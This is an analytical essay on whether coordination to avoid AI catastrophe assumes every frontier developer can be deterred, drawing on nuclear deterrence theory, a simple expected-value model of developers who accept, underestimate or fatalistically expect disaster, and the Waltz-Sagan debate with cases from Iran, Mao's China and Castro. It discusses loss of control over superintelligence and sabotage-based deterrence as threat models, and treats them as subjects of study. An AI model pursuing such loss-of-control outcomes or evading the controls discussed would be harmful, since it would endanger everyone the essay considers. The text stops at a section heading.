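# Does coordination on AI risk assume that every developer is a rational, deterrable actor?

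## What it takes to deter someone

Coordination on AI risk is the effort to get the organisations that build advanced AI to hold back from steps that could end in disaster. It mainly concerns frontier developers, the companies or arms of a state that build the most capable AI models of their time. Many researchers have in mind a disaster in which people lose control of a superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all mental tasks. That would be a shared catastrophe, harming the developer who caused it along with everyone else. Many proposals for avoiding it rely on mutual restraint, in which each party holds back on condition that the others do.

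Suppose five developers agree to train nothing beyond a certain level of ability until somebody knows how to control it. Four keep their word because the people who run them think a failure could kill them and their families. The head of the fifth has read the same research and rates the danger just as high, but does not consider the disaster a decisive loss. Going ahead despite that danger would mean accepting catastrophe. The fifth developer is a likely holdout, a party that stays outside an agreement or breaks it. Could anything else restrain it? Strategists have argued over a similar problem since the early decades of nuclear weapons, and they have a fairly exact vocabulary for it.

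### Punishment and denial

Deterring people means persuading them that they are better off not acting. *Deterrence Theory for the Coming Decade*, a paper on US security policy, says they can be persuaded by the belief that the attempt would probably fail or that success would bring them too much harm to be worthwhile. Deterrence by denial makes an act likely to fail, whatever the actor fears. Deterrence by punishment threatens harm that the actor would rather avoid.

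The terms "deterrence by punishment" and "deterrence by denial" go back to the American political scientist Glenn Snyder, who used them in a 1959 monograph and then tried to combine deterrence and defence in a single theory in *Deterrence and Defense* (1961). For Snyder, deterrence works on an enemy's intentions and defence on its capability to do harm. Yamashita, in *Glenn Snyder's Deterrence Theory and NATO's Deterrence Strategy during the Cold War*, sets out the usual trade-off between the two kinds of deterrence. Punishment hurts more than denial, but the threat is less certain, since a state may shrink from a retaliation that would be hugely destructive and could bring the same in return. Snyder himself thought that nobody could draw an absolutely sharp line between the two, and some AI proposals involve both. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposed standoff in which states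 deter each other's bids for AI dominance by threatening sabotage, an attack on a data centre would both cost the owner money, which is punishment, and stop the project, which is denial.

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, the opening chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling separates brute force from coercion. Brute force works against weeds and floods as well as armies, because it does not depend on what the other side wants. Coercion needs a victim with something to lose. Prison can serve either purpose, and Schelling distinguishes the two by whether success means many prisoners, because criminals are locked up, or few, because people are frightened out of crime. A driver who noses into a junction is threatening a collision, and the threat works only if someone in the other vehicle values his car and his limbs.

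A threat must also meet conditions unrelated to how frightening it is. The target has to know which behaviour will bring the harm and believe that compliance will avert it. "The prospect of certain death may stun him, but it gives him no choice," Schelling writes. In the following chapter, *The Art of Commitment*, he adds that a threat cannot work on someone who is unable to hear it, understand it or control himself.

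### What "rational" means

In deterrence theory, "rational" means less than it does in ordinary speech. According to Zagare (2013), in *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*, most game theorists call players rational when they take actions that they believe will further their goals. Those goals may rest on bad information or strong emotion, and "they might even be disastrous". Zagare contrasts this instrumental rationality with a more demanding kind, in which a nearly all-knowing decision-maker coolly weighs every possible course of action. Leaders plainly do not decide that way, but deterrence theory does not require them to. Cimbala (2017), in *Nuclear Proliferation in the Twenty-First Century*, makes the same point as a criticism, writing that the theory has "a rationality of means but not of ends".

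Not everyone accepts such a narrow definition of rationality. In *Strategic Rationality Is Not Enough*, a study of Hitler's Germany for the US Army War College, Jablonsky (1991) recounts a dispute between two theorists over whether Satan is rational. Abraham Kaplan thought Satan was a fool. He argued that a paranoid who waits until dark to attack his supposed persecutors may be a good strategist but is not a model of reason. Felix Oppenheim replied that ends cannot be rational or irrational. On his view, Satan is dangerous precisely because he pursues diabolical goals rationally. Jablonsky keeps the narrow definition and judges the morality of goals separately, so a state can count as rational if it pursues "crazy" ends by well-chosen means.

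The narrow definition is also more useful for thinking about AI developers, because it separates how competently a developer pursues its aims from whether those aims allow others to deter it. The head of the fifth firm can be prudent and well informed and still have no reason to stop. Payne (2026), in *Fundamental Deterrence Challenges and Tailoring*, makes this point about states, calling it a dangerous mistake to assume that a rational opponent must be deterrable. Payne argues that deterrence requires some "space" in the opponent's decision-making, meaning a willingness, however grudging, to step back from the goal. Without that willingness, a better threat will not help. Payne is promoting a larger and more varied US arsenal, but the argument does not depend on that policy.

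Game theory gives the same conclusion in a stricter form. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat "capable" if it hurts, meaning that the target would prefer the status quo to having the threat carried out. A threat is "credible" if the party making it would really want to carry it out. In one of Zagare's games, a Challenger decides whether to demand a change, a Defender decides whether to resist, and the Challenger then decides whether to fight or back down. Suppose the Challenger likes getting its way best, followed by fighting, the status quo and backing down, and the Defender would rather fight than give in.

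We can solve the game by working backward from the last step, where the Challenger fights because it prefers fighting to backing down. The Defender foresees this and resists anyway, because conceding is worse. The Challenger foresees both moves and makes its demand, because it prefers a fight to the status quo. Deterrence fails even though neither player miscalculates and the Defender's threat is entirely believable. Zagare shows that deterrence always fails when the threat is not capable. Many theorists of nuclear deterrence instead used the game of Chicken, which assumes that both players fear a collision more than any other outcome.

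### Four ways not to be afraid

The inequality below puts these ideas into numbers. It is a home-made illustration, not a model from the literature, and its values are arbitrary.

Let holding back be worth 0 to a developer. If it makes an attempt, other parties stop it with probability q, at a cost S to the developer that covers any penalty as well as the wasted effort. If the attempt goes through, disaster follows with probability r, and the developer values it at −D. Otherwise the developer wins a prize worth G. A developer who acts consistently on these values proceeds if

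(1 − q)[(1 − r)G − rD] − qS > 0

Most of the inequality above is old. Yamashita gives a rule from the political scientist Alexander George that deterrence is likely to succeed when p(C + R) > (1 − p)B, where p is the probability of retaliation, C and R are the cost and the damage that the aggressor expects, and B is the benefit of attacking. The inequality above has the same form when D is 0. In George's rule, all the harm comes from the party doing the deterring. The term rD adds the harm that a developer of dangerous AI faces from its own act.

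Suppose a developer values the prize at 10 and a disaster at −100, the chance of disaster is one in five, and nobody will stop the attempt (G = 10, D = 100, r = 0.2, q = 0). Proceeding is worth 8 − 20, or −12, so the developer holds back purely out of fear of disaster, without anyone threatening or obstructing it. This is why mutual restraint can look so easy when every developer is afraid.

For a developer who accepts catastrophe, D is 0, and if the other values stay the same, proceeding is worth +8. With these numbers the break-even point for D is 40, so even a developer who thought the disaster three times as bad as the prize was good would still go ahead, for an expected gain of 2. A successionist, someone who thinks it could be good for AI to replace humanity, might even count the outcome as a gain.

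An optimist dreads the disaster as much as anyone but thinks it very unlikely. With D back at 100 and r at 0.01, proceeding is worth 9.9 − 1, or +8.9, slightly more than for the developer who does not mind the disaster at all. Any estimate of the risk below about 9% makes proceeding look worthwhile. Military history has many such optimists. Cimbala argues that, on the evidence available in 1914, the prospect of a long and ruinous war should have deterred Europe's leaders, but they invented a future in which fast mobilisation and prompt offensives would make the war short.

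A fatalist thinks the disaster is equally likely whether or not they hold back, usually because somebody else will go ahead. The expected loss is 20 either way, so holding back is worth −20 and proceeding is worth −12. The fatalist therefore gains 8 by proceeding, despite fearing the outcome and estimating the risk soberly. This is another form of Schelling's condition about compliance, since the fatalist sees no way to avoid the harm by behaving well. Faris (2025), in *Tailoring Deterrence*, quotes a Japanese prince's account of the decision for war in 1941, which described the country as "doomed to collapse even without war". A few months earlier Dean Acheson, then at the US State Department, had assured President Roosevelt that no rational Japanese could expect an attack on the United States to bring anything but disaster. Acheson may have been right about what they expected, but he was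 wrong to assume that they saw a safer alternative.

In practice, the types overlap. A developer with D at 60 and r at 0.2 holds back because proceeding is worth −4, and so does one with D at 100 and r at 0.12, for whom it is worth −3.2. But for a developer with both the milder dread (D at 60) and the milder estimate (r at 0.12), proceeding is worth +1.6. A developer who is only a little less worried than the rest on both counts can therefore break an agreement without being a fanatic.

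The remedy depends on the type of person. Evidence about the danger can persuade an optimist to stop, but it gives no reason to stop to someone who already accepts the estimate and does not mind the result. A fatalist needs assurance that others will hold back too. If the fatalist in the example came to believe that holding back would cut the chance of disaster from 20% to below 12%, holding back would become the better choice, and mutual restraint that visibly works could create that belief. Formal models of an AI race also include the rivals' choices, so they show more precisely how one developer's decision depends on what it expects from others.

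### What sanctions can and cannot do

The calculations so far assume that nobody tries to stop the developer. If other parties catch and halt half of all attempts (q = 0.5), proceeding is worth 4 − 0.5S to both the developer who accepts catastrophe and the fatalist, where S is the size of the sanction. A sanction above 8 therefore deters them. If the other parties halt four in five attempts, a sanction above 2 is enough.

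| Developer | Gain from proceeding if nobody interferes | Sanction needed at q = 0.5 | Sanction needed at q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears the disaster | −12 | none | none |
| Accepts catastrophe | +8 | more than 8 | more than 2 |
| Optimist | +8.9 | more than 8.9 | more than about 2.2 |
| Fatalist | +8 | more than 8 | more than 2 |

Deterrence depends more on the probability q than on the size of the sanction, because a higher q makes the sanction more likely and the prize less likely. Raising q from 0.4 to 0.8 cuts the necessary sanction from 12 to 2. With q at 0.1, the sanction has to exceed 72, and a threat that large raises the doubt Yamashita describes about whether anyone would carry it out. Research on crime supports the emphasis on probability. Tyler (2025), in *Perceptual Deterrence*, reviews a large empirical literature for policymakers and concludes that the perceived certainty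 of punishment affects behavior more than any other factor. Many of the offenders in that literature keep the proceeds even when the police catch them later, so it supports the general lesson better than it supports any number here. Perception still matters for developers, because one who underestimates q will make the attempt and fail at the true rate.

Someone who accepts catastrophe may therefore still be quite easy to deter. The head of the fifth firm may not care if humanity ends, yet still fear prison or losing the company. Anyone willing to risk the world for a prize can at least be threatened with losing the chance to win it. The advice in Faris for dealing with states, which is to find out what the opponent values and base the threat on that, applies here too.

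Indifference to sanctions is separate from indifference to the disaster, and rarer among people who run large organisations. Trager and Zagorcheva's *Deterring Terrorism* describes, and later disputes, the familiar claim that some terrorists are "willing to die" and so cannot be deterred by any punishment. It also describes the claim that terrorists lack a "return address" against which anyone could retaliate. A frontier developer usually has one. But suppose a developer's leaders care neither about the disaster nor about anything others might do to them, so that D and S are both 0. Proceeding is then worth 8(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is below 1. Even if the others stopped 99 attempts in 100, trying would be worth 0.08, so this developer would try.

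Only a q near 1 stops such a developer, and it does so by making attempts fail, not by discouraging them. This is what Schelling called brute force, and it requires a much higher q than deterrence does. A q of 0.9 and a moderate sanction keep a deterrable developer from ever trying, but one who cannot be deterred keeps trying. If each of ten attempts independently has a 10% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 65%. With q at 0.99, it is still nearly 10%.

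### Three restraints

Three things can keep a developer from going ahead: fear of the shared catastrophe (the term rD in the inequality), fear of a sanction that others impose (qS), and physical inability (the factor 1 − q). A developer who does not fear the catastrophe may still fear the sanction, and one who fears neither may still be unable to act. The argument that some developers do not fear the catastrophe is a serious objection to any plan that relies on that fear alone, but it does not settle how well a plan with inspectors or control over the chip supply would work. Historians and strategists have long disputed whether leaders of nuclear-armed states have ever been beyond deterrence, and much of the dispute depends on which of these restraints each side means.

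Fear of the catastrophe can restrain a developer without inspectors or courts, even when nobody is watching. Sanctions and physical controls need someone to detect the attempt and accept the consequences of acting, and the parties most likely to do so are those who still fear the disaster. If one developer among five is indifferent, four willing enforcers remain. If four were indifferent, sanctions and physical controls would probably weaken too, because almost nobody would be left to apply them, unless a government outside the group took over enforcement. Payne recommends asking in advance whether an opponent understands the threat, fears it, believes it and has room to back down. If several answers are no, Payne would give another strategy priority, and in some cases only physical control of the opponent will work.

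Those answers are hard to get, partly because people have reasons to misreport their own fears. Schelling borrows an example from Joseph Conrad's novel *The Secret Agent*, in which an anarchist chemist walks freely past the London police with explosives in his coat and a detonator in his hand. He is safe only because the police believe he would really blow himself up. A developer might likewise benefit if rivals thought it did not mind catastrophe, since they might then give up trying to frighten it. Another might hide such indifference to stay inside an agreement and learn what the others are doing. Public statements are therefore weak evidence of whether a developer fears catastrophe.

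A developer is also an organization of many people, which gives other parties more ways to stop it than the inequality implies. Schelling notes that during the bombing of London in 1940, the bombs threatened ordinary Londoners with pain. A few casualties would not sway Churchill, but for him the bombs caused inefficiency by disrupting transport and making people afraid to go to work. Coercion of individuals thus acted like brute force against their leader. Similarly, the head of an AI company who cares nothing for extinction or prison still needs engineers, chip suppliers and a bank. If fear of the law keeps enough of them away, the project stops regardless of what the head is willing to risk.

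## Whether states driven by ideology can be deterred

Several governments have seemed like the developer who does not count disaster as a decisive loss. Their leaders preached that history or God would reward them even if there were a nuclear war, and Western strategists asked whether a nuclear threat could deter people who believed that. The best-known version of this debate is between the American political scientists Kenneth Waltz and Scott Sagan, and much of the debate over the past two decades has been about Iran.

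### Rulers who want a country to rule

Waltz made the optimistic case in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons: More May Be Better*, a 1981 Adelphi Paper for the International Institute for Strategic Studies. A government that launches a conventional war can hope to win, or to lose with bearable losses, and governments often misjudge both. Nuclear weapons leave much less to misjudge, because an attacker can see, without calculating the balance of forces, that a few of the enemy's warheads might survive and land on its cities. Waltz pointed out that about a quarter of Egyptians lived in four cities and about a quarter of Syrians in three. He doubted that any government would risk those cities, since rulers want to have a country left to rule.

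Whatever his ideology, a leader can be deterred if he would rather keep power than lose it, even if he sincerely hates the enemy and expects paradise. Waltz thought it safe to assume that leaders have this preference, because someone indifferent to consequences would be unlikely to hold power for long. Of the three restraints that can hold a developer back, Waltz relies on fear of a sanction, one so large and so likely that even a careless ruler will take it into account.

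In *A nuclear Iran*, the transcript of a February 2007 debate at Columbia University, Sagan answers Waltz, who gave a blunter version of the case. Waltz said that only nine countries had acquired nuclear weapons in more than fifty years, and that all of them had then behaved cautiously, including China during the Cultural Revolution. He also hypothesised that nobody attacks a nuclear-armed country in ways that threaten its "manifestly vital interests", and called this true without exception. He thought it would be strange if Iran did not want the bomb, since it had unstable neighbours and the United States had put it on an "axis of evil" with Iraq and then invaded Iraq. He concluded by telling the audience to "sleep well".

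The word "manifestly" lets a defender of the hypothesis dismiss some apparent counterexamples. Egypt and Syria attacked Israeli forces in occupied territory in 1973, when Israel very probably had nuclear weapons. Pakistani troops crossed into Indian-held Kashmir in 1999, a year after India and Pakistan had both tested nuclear weapons. Waltz could correctly reply that neither attack threatened the survival of the state, but the hypothesis is hard to refute if its defender can decide which interests were vital.

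In *Why Iran Should Get the Bomb*, a 2012 article in *Foreign Affairs*, Waltz blamed instability in the Middle East on Israel's nuclear monopoly there and expected an Iranian bomb to restore balance. He described Iran's rulers as sane men who wanted to survive. As evidence, he cited their recent threat to close the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, over a European embargo, which they had not carried out.

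Part of Waltz's confidence came from his general theory of international politics, which compares states to firms in a market. Competition ruins firms that calculate badly, so the survivors come to behave alike. Cimbala rejects the comparison because no single firm sets the terms of an ideal market, whereas the leading states largely make the international system. In his account, Napoleon and Hitler saw the order around them "as a series of swinging doors" and tried to change it. The comparison is also weak because nuclear war has never eliminated a reckless government, so states have not gone through anything like the thousands of bankruptcies that discipline firms.

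### Believers who might welcome the end

The historian Bernard Lewis disputed the one assumption Waltz needed. In the *Wall Street Journal* of 8 August 2006, Lewis argued that mutual assured destruction would attract people with an apocalyptic outlook instead of restraining them. He had in mind Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, and his circle. As evidence he cited a passage by Ayatollah Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, in an Iranian school textbook, which offered the reader either freedom through victory or the greater freedom of martyrdom. Lewis was describing someone for whom the sanction S in the earlier inequality is negative, so a bigger threat would make an attack more attractive.

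Lewis also named 22 August as a possible date for an attack, calling it far from certain but worth bearing in mind. Iran had promised to answer an international offer on its nuclear programme by then, and that year the date coincided with the anniversary of the Prophet Muhammad's night journey to Jerusalem and heaven. That day, Iran delivered a written reply to the negotiators. This does not support the claim about Iran's motives, but it does not refute it either, especially as Iran had no nuclear weapon to use.

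Bar (2011) argues in *Can Cold War Deterrence Apply to a Nuclear Iran?* that a leader's public religious claims can make him harder to deter, even if he doesn't believe them. Ahmadinejad said that he communicated with the Hidden Imam, the leader whose return Iran's Shiites await. Some members of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force that protects the revolution, purportedly believed that fighting the Imam's enemies could hasten that return. A leader who has publicly claimed heavenly protection finds it hard to retreat, and politicians who compete in such claims could push a crisis further than any of them intended.

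Bar also reports the opposing view of James Lindsay and Ray Takeyh, who judged that Iran's rulers preferred power to ideological purity and noted that Iran had never given chemical weapons to its armed allies abroad. Bar answers that precedent is weak evidence and that testing the optimists' theory and finding it wrong would do too much harm. Someone could accept this second point and still think Lindsay and Takeyh are probably right about Iran, because it concerns how much risk of error is acceptable.

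A version of Lewis's claim still appears in *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026). The article quotes a 1980 sermon by Ali Khamenei, later Iran's supreme leader, which described martyrdom and worldly victory as two roads and added, "Both are victory for us." Isfahani, the research director of an Iranian opposition group, concludes that fear of destruction means little to such a government and that outsiders should finish it off. But the same article describes the government as having killed tens of thousands of citizens to "keep its grip on power". That fits Waltz's account of rulers, since people who found death as good as survival would have no need to kill to stay in power.

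The sermon's setting also matters, because Khamenei preached it at the first Friday prayers after Iraq invaded Iran, when he had every reason to tell frightened listeners that they could not lose. People who praise martyrs generally assume that their community will survive to honour them, so a government's readiness to send soldiers to their deaths does not show that it would sacrifice the whole nation. Small groups with no country to lose, such as the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, may be different. A textbook passage about martyrdom is not evidence that a state's leaders want its end, which is what Lewis needed to show.

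### How deterrence fails among the sane

Keith Payne holds that deterrence may be impossible even against a rational opponent. In *The Fallacies of Cold War Deterrence and a New Direction* (2001), he argues that a rational opponent can still surprise a deterrer who does not know what that opponent values, believes or hears from advisers. A general theory therefore cannot establish in advance whether a particular government can be deterred.

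Payne also thinks that strategists learned the wrong lesson from the Cold War. As Bar reports the argument, people look back knowing that no nuclear war came, and they mostly remember the calmer period after the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. Bar adds that adversaries who backed down often did so for reasons unrelated to the other side's signals, which they had missed or misread. If so, governments have given their threats too much credit. A deterrer who knows little about an opponent may also underestimate deterrence by mistaking a slogan for a plan, as Lewis arguably did.

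Sagan's objection would stand even if every head of government were as Waltz describes. In the 2007 debate, Sagan says that nuclear weapons are in the hands of "imperfect, normal human beings inside imperfect, normal organizations". Cimbala summarises Sagan's research as showing that military organisations tend to favour striking first once war looks inevitable. This is often sensible with conventional forces, but in a nuclear crisis the other side may notice the preparations and strike first for the same reason, which could start a war that neither government wanted.

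Accidents are the clearest example. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) recounts how, during the Cuban crisis, a sentry at an air base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at an intruder climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. Because of faulty wiring, the alarm that sounded at Volk Field in Wisconsin was the order to take off. Pilots there, who knew there would be no practice alerts, were heading for the runway in nuclear-armed interceptors when an officer drove out and stopped them. No adversary had done anything, and neither President Kennedy nor the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had made a decision that a better threat could have changed.

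People inside an organisation also have their own interests. Abdul Qadeer Khan, who ran Pakistan's main uranium enrichment laboratory, sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Pakistan's government has always denied approving the sales. A threat of retaliation against Pakistan would have done little to stop him if he expected the sales to stay secret.

In the 2007 debate, Sagan also complained that Americans were combining "proliferation fatalism", the belief that only force could stop an Iranian bomb, with "deterrence optimism", the belief that an Iranian bomb would be manageable. People who think only force could stop the bomb are tempted to reassure themselves that it would be manageable, which gives them less reason to keep trying to prevent it.

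The worry about organisations is strongest in Iran's case, because the Guards are both an armed service and the keepers of the revolution's ideology. If they held the weapons, their attitude to death would matter more than the average Iranian leader's. Bar wrote in 2011 that Guards officers already staffed the supreme leader's office and filtered what reached him. Some analysts found the Guards' influence reassuring, since the Guards own a large business empire and should want to preserve it. Bar accepts that they have material interests but thinks the way they make decisions favours brinkmanship. He adds that the leader's office, the Guards and the clergy could each be rational and still together produce an irrational decision.

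Recent events give this worry more weight. American and Israeli strikes killed Khamenei in February 2026, and his son Mojtaba succeeded him but has not appeared in public. *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (Perry, 2026) cites former Iranian and Israeli intelligence figures who say that the Guards may now dominate key decisions. According to Isfahani, on 20 March Iran fired two missiles towards the base at Diego Garcia, some 4,000 kilometres away and about twice its declared limit on missile range. The government denied the launch, but its own media reported it. Isfahani attributes it to commanders acting for an absent leader. If this one commentator's inference is right, commanders broke a limit set by the supreme leader in the first weeks when it was unclear whether the supreme leader was in charge.

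### Mao and Castro

In November 1957 Mao Zedong came close to accepting nuclear catastrophe at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow. He said that a nuclear war might kill half of the world's 2.7 billion people, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be gone, and the whole world would become socialist. In time, he said, the population would recover.

China tested its first nuclear weapon on 16 October 1964 and promised the same day never to use such weapons first. It then kept a small arsenal for decades, apparently with most warheads stored apart from their missiles, and did not field a missile able to reach most of the United States until the early 1980s. Waltz favours this kind of evidence. In 1957, moreover, Mao had no nuclear weapons and faced an American government that had threatened to use them, so he stood to gain by convincing Washington that such threats would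 not move him.

The record is more mixed than Waltz suggests. In March 1969 Chinese troops ambushed Soviet border guards on a disputed island in the Ussuri River, although the Soviet Union had thousands of warheads and China had very few. Soviet officials hinted at a strike on Chinese nuclear sites. By the autumn China's leaders had agreed to talks and were leaving Beijing for fear of an attack. Mao took a risk that most leaders would have refused, but when the danger of nuclear attack seemed real, his government behaved as if it wanted to avoid one. Poverty may also partly explain China's restraint in building weapons. The Pentagon estimated that China had more than 600 warheads in 2024 and expected the arsenal to keep growing.

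On the night of 26 October 1962, Fidel Castro wrote to Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, he argued, the Soviet Union should never let them strike first with nuclear weapons, and that would be the moment to remove the danger for good. Khrushchev agreed on 28 October to withdraw his missiles from the island. Two days later he replied to Castro that the proposal was for a first strike and would have started a thermonuclear world war. Castro protested that he had meant a response to an invasion, not an unprovoked attack. He did not deny knowing the consequences for Cuba, and in 1992 he told Robert McNamara, the former US defence secretary, that the country would have been totally destroyed.

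Castro may be the best example in nuclear history of a leader who recommended his own country's ruin. But he reasoned more like a fatalist than like Lewis's believer. He thought the United States would invade whatever Cuba did, so holding back would save nothing. The settlement addressed that belief by including an American assurance that there would be no invasion.

Castro's advice did not matter, though, because he did not control the missiles. On 27 October Moscow again told its commander in Cuba not to use nuclear weapons without permission. In November the Soviet envoy Anastas Mikoyan decided not to leave the Cubans the shorter-range weapons that the Americans had not discovered. The case shows that a leader can be willing to see nuclear weapons used and be stopped because someone else controls them. It is not evidence that Castro himself would have responded to deterrence.

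### Iran before and after the bombing

Bar's main historical evidence against Iran's rationality is its war with Iraq. By mid-1982 Iran had recovered most of its lost territory, but Khomeini fought on for six more years because he considered removing Saddam Hussein a religious duty. In July 1988 he accepted a United Nations ceasefire resolution and compared doing so to drinking poison. By then Iraqi forces were advancing with the help of chemical weapons, the US Navy had sunk Iranian ships, and Revolutionary Guards commander Mohsen Rezaei had reported that victory would take years and require weapons Iran lacked, including nuclear weapons.

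Waltz's side can fairly say that Khomeini put the survival of the Islamic Republic above what he had called a duty, which is good evidence that Iran's leaders did not want the state to perish. But Bar's side can reply that he did so only after six years and an enormous number of deaths. A nuclear crisis would not allow that kind of delay, so the episode is poor evidence that Iran's leaders would recognise the danger in time.

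Iran has shown a different sort of caution in its nuclear programme. US intelligence agencies judged in 2007 that Iran had halted its organised weapons work in 2003. It kept enriching uranium, and in 2021 began enriching to 60%, which is close to weapons grade, but it did not build a bomb. EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026) reports the last estimate of the 60% stockpile by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, which was 440.9 kilograms on 13 June 2025. By the agency's usual yardstick, that would be enough for about ten bombs if enriched further.

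Religion was one of the stated reasons for stopping short. *Could Iran legalize nuclear bombs?* (Goldberg, 2026) describes a fatwa, or religious ruling, from the early 2000s in which Khamenei declared nuclear weapons forbidden, and which Iran cited at an emergency IAEA meeting in August 2005. Bar wrote in 2011 that nobody had ever substantiated the ruling, and Isfahani says that it banned only the use of nuclear weapons. Iranian state media were still praising it in July 2026 (Press TV, *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence*, 2026). A government's ideology can evidently give it reasons for restraint as well as for recklessness, although nobody outside the leadership can say how much this ruling influenced Iran's decision.

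In April 2025, Ali Larijani, an adviser to Khamenei, warned that an attack could force Iran to build a nuclear bomb despite the prohibition on nuclear weapons. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that June. INSS's *From Nuclear Threshold to Nuclear Weapons?* records that in October another adviser, Ali Shamkhani, told Iranian television he would support building a bomb if he could return to the 1990s, when he was defence minister. Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026 and killed Khamenei that day.

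A year later such talk had become common. Sharifi's *With War In Limbo, Influential Iranian Officials Openly Call For A Nuclear Bomb* reported on 20 October 2026 that Khamenei's death had weakened the political taboo, even if it had not cancelled the fatwa. On 30 October the cleric who heads the council overseeing Friday sermons called a new nuclear doctrine a national demand. The Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, followed on 12 November with a statement that considering withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and "establishing the necessary deterrence" had become unavoidable, as quoted in Tasnim's *Revising Iran's Defense Doctrine Inevitable* (2026). On 22 November Mohammad Jafar Asadi, a senior general, said that religious rulings on making nuclear bombs could change with circumstances, but left the decision to qualified jurists.

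None of this amounts to a decision. Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026) notes that the supreme leader has the last word on leaving the treaty, and that Rezaei, the wartime Guards commander who now heads the national security council, had said in early November that Iran had not decided whether to change its doctrine. Rezaei had also suggested that Iran might leave the treaty if hostilities resumed, according to Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026). Goldberg's article on Asadi's remarks found no formal reversal of the fatwa. Zamirirad (2026), in *Irans Nukleardoktrin im Wandel*, sums up the change in doctrine as a move from calculated latency (being able to build a bomb without building it) to calculated ambiguity (keeping others unsure).

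Iranian officials give ordinary reasons for wanting a bomb, and those reasons concern survival rather than a glorious end. The lawmaker Mohammad-Saleh Jokar wants one to prevent more American strikes. Their argument, which Waltz could have made, is that Iran stopped at the threshold and suffered two wars, so it should acquire what has protected others. Leaders with darker motives would be unlikely to announce them, but these public statements fit Waltz's account better than Lewis's.

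However, they are not reassuring for anyone who wants to stop Iran with threats. The Assembly quotes the supreme leader as saying that people who think concessions could end American hostility are "seriously mistaken". Schelling's condition about compliance is not met here, because Iran's leaders may greatly fear another attack and still see nothing to gain from giving in. More bombing could destroy more centrifuges and also strengthen that belief.

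Isfahani reads the new talk as the government introducing a change of policy in stages, and prefers this to two milder readings, that Iran is bluffing or that it is preparing a concession to trade in negotiations. Outsiders would normally test such readings against what Iran does at its nuclear sites, but for now they have mostly its statements to go on. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported on 13 November that Iran had let no inspectors back into the sites bombed in the 2025 war. Inspectors had also never seen the enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared the day before the war began. The agency cannot establish how much enriched uranium Iran now has or where it is.

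### What a quiet record can show

No government has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945. Waltz treats that as close to proof, but there are few relevant cases. The nine nuclear states have had the bomb for a combined total of almost 500 years. If each state had a 0.6% chance per year of deliberately using one, there would still be about a one in twenty chance of seeing no use over that period. This is a simple calculation, not one taken from the literature.

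Most of those years belong to governments that nobody thought suicidal. If only Mao's China from 1964 to 1976 and North Korea since 2006 count as tests of the worry about ideology, 32 years remain. The yearly chance of a nuclear attack could then be as high as 9% before the absence of one became equally surprising. Nothing suggests that the true figure is close to 9%, and the calculation treats the years as independent, which they are not. It shows only that the record cannot rule out a risk that most people would find intolerable.

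The other difficulty, which more years of peace would not solve, is that a government deterred from attacking looks the same from outside as one that never wanted to attack. Cimbala calls the absence of a major war between the superpowers "overdetermined" because memories of the Second World War, domestic politics and technology all pushed towards peace, and both sides could get most of what they wanted without fighting. With so many causes, nobody can measure how much the nuclear threat contributed. Sagan's near-accidents show that some of the peace was also due to luck.

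Documents can help a little. Historians know from Castro's letter that he was prepared to see nuclear weapons used, and from the Soviet orders what stopped it. For most crises no such documents are public, and leaders' public words are unreliable because a weak state, like Conrad's chemist, can gain by seeming reckless. Some of the analysts Bar disputes think Iran's apocalyptic rhetoric is such a pose. A leader who is posing gives the same speeches as one who means them, so only a crisis would show the difference.

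On balance the cases support Waltz's view of leaders' motives, since Mao and Khomeini both talked as though some cause mattered more than survival, but drew back when their states were in serious danger. The cases also support Sagan's view of how likely things are to go wrong anyway. No nuclear power has been led by the believer Lewis describes, who is eager for the state's destruction, though Castro is a reminder that someone may accept destruction without being eager for it.

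### A chosen attack and an unintended disaster

The restraint of Mao and Khomeini does not show that the heads of AI companies will also draw back from disaster, even though most of them are richer and more comfortable than either man was. Whoever orders a nuclear attack knows that the weapon will destroy a city and that the victim or its allies will probably retaliate. An AI disaster can happen without anyone choosing it, or anything that looks like it, because a developer who expects success can train a more capable model, believe the safety tests, and turn out to be wrong.

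Suppose the prize in the earlier inequality is worth 10 and nobody interferes. If going ahead has a 95% chance of bringing ruin, as an attack on a well-armed nuclear state might, a leader holds back as long as ruin seems even about half a unit worse than the status quo, as it would to almost anyone. If the chance is 5%, ruin has to seem 190 units worse. Even at its most reassuring, then, the nuclear record shows that leaders avoid nearly certain destruction. It provides little evidence about whether they fear destruction enough to give up a large prize over a modest, disputed chance of it.

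Waltz could also assume that every ruler understood what nuclear weapons do, because the world had seen Hiroshima and Nagasaki. No AI system has yet caused a disaster on the scale that worries researchers, and well-informed people disagree about whether one could. A state also gets most of the value of its nuclear weapons without using them, so it loses very little by holding back, whereas a frontier developer that stops training gives up what it was trying to obtain.

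Sagan's part of the debate applies to AI better than Waltz's. The bear incident at Duluth resembles an AI accident more than any of Mao's decisions does, because the danger came from people following procedures inside an organisation whose leaders dreaded the result. Castro's case also raises the question of who else would have to agree before a willing developer could act. But a threat of retaliation can only influence a choice that somebody recognises as dangerous. If a developer sincerely expects the next model to be safe, other parties have to threaten retaliation for the training itself, well before any disaster, and be able to tell when that training is happening.

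## The view that rival states will deter each other

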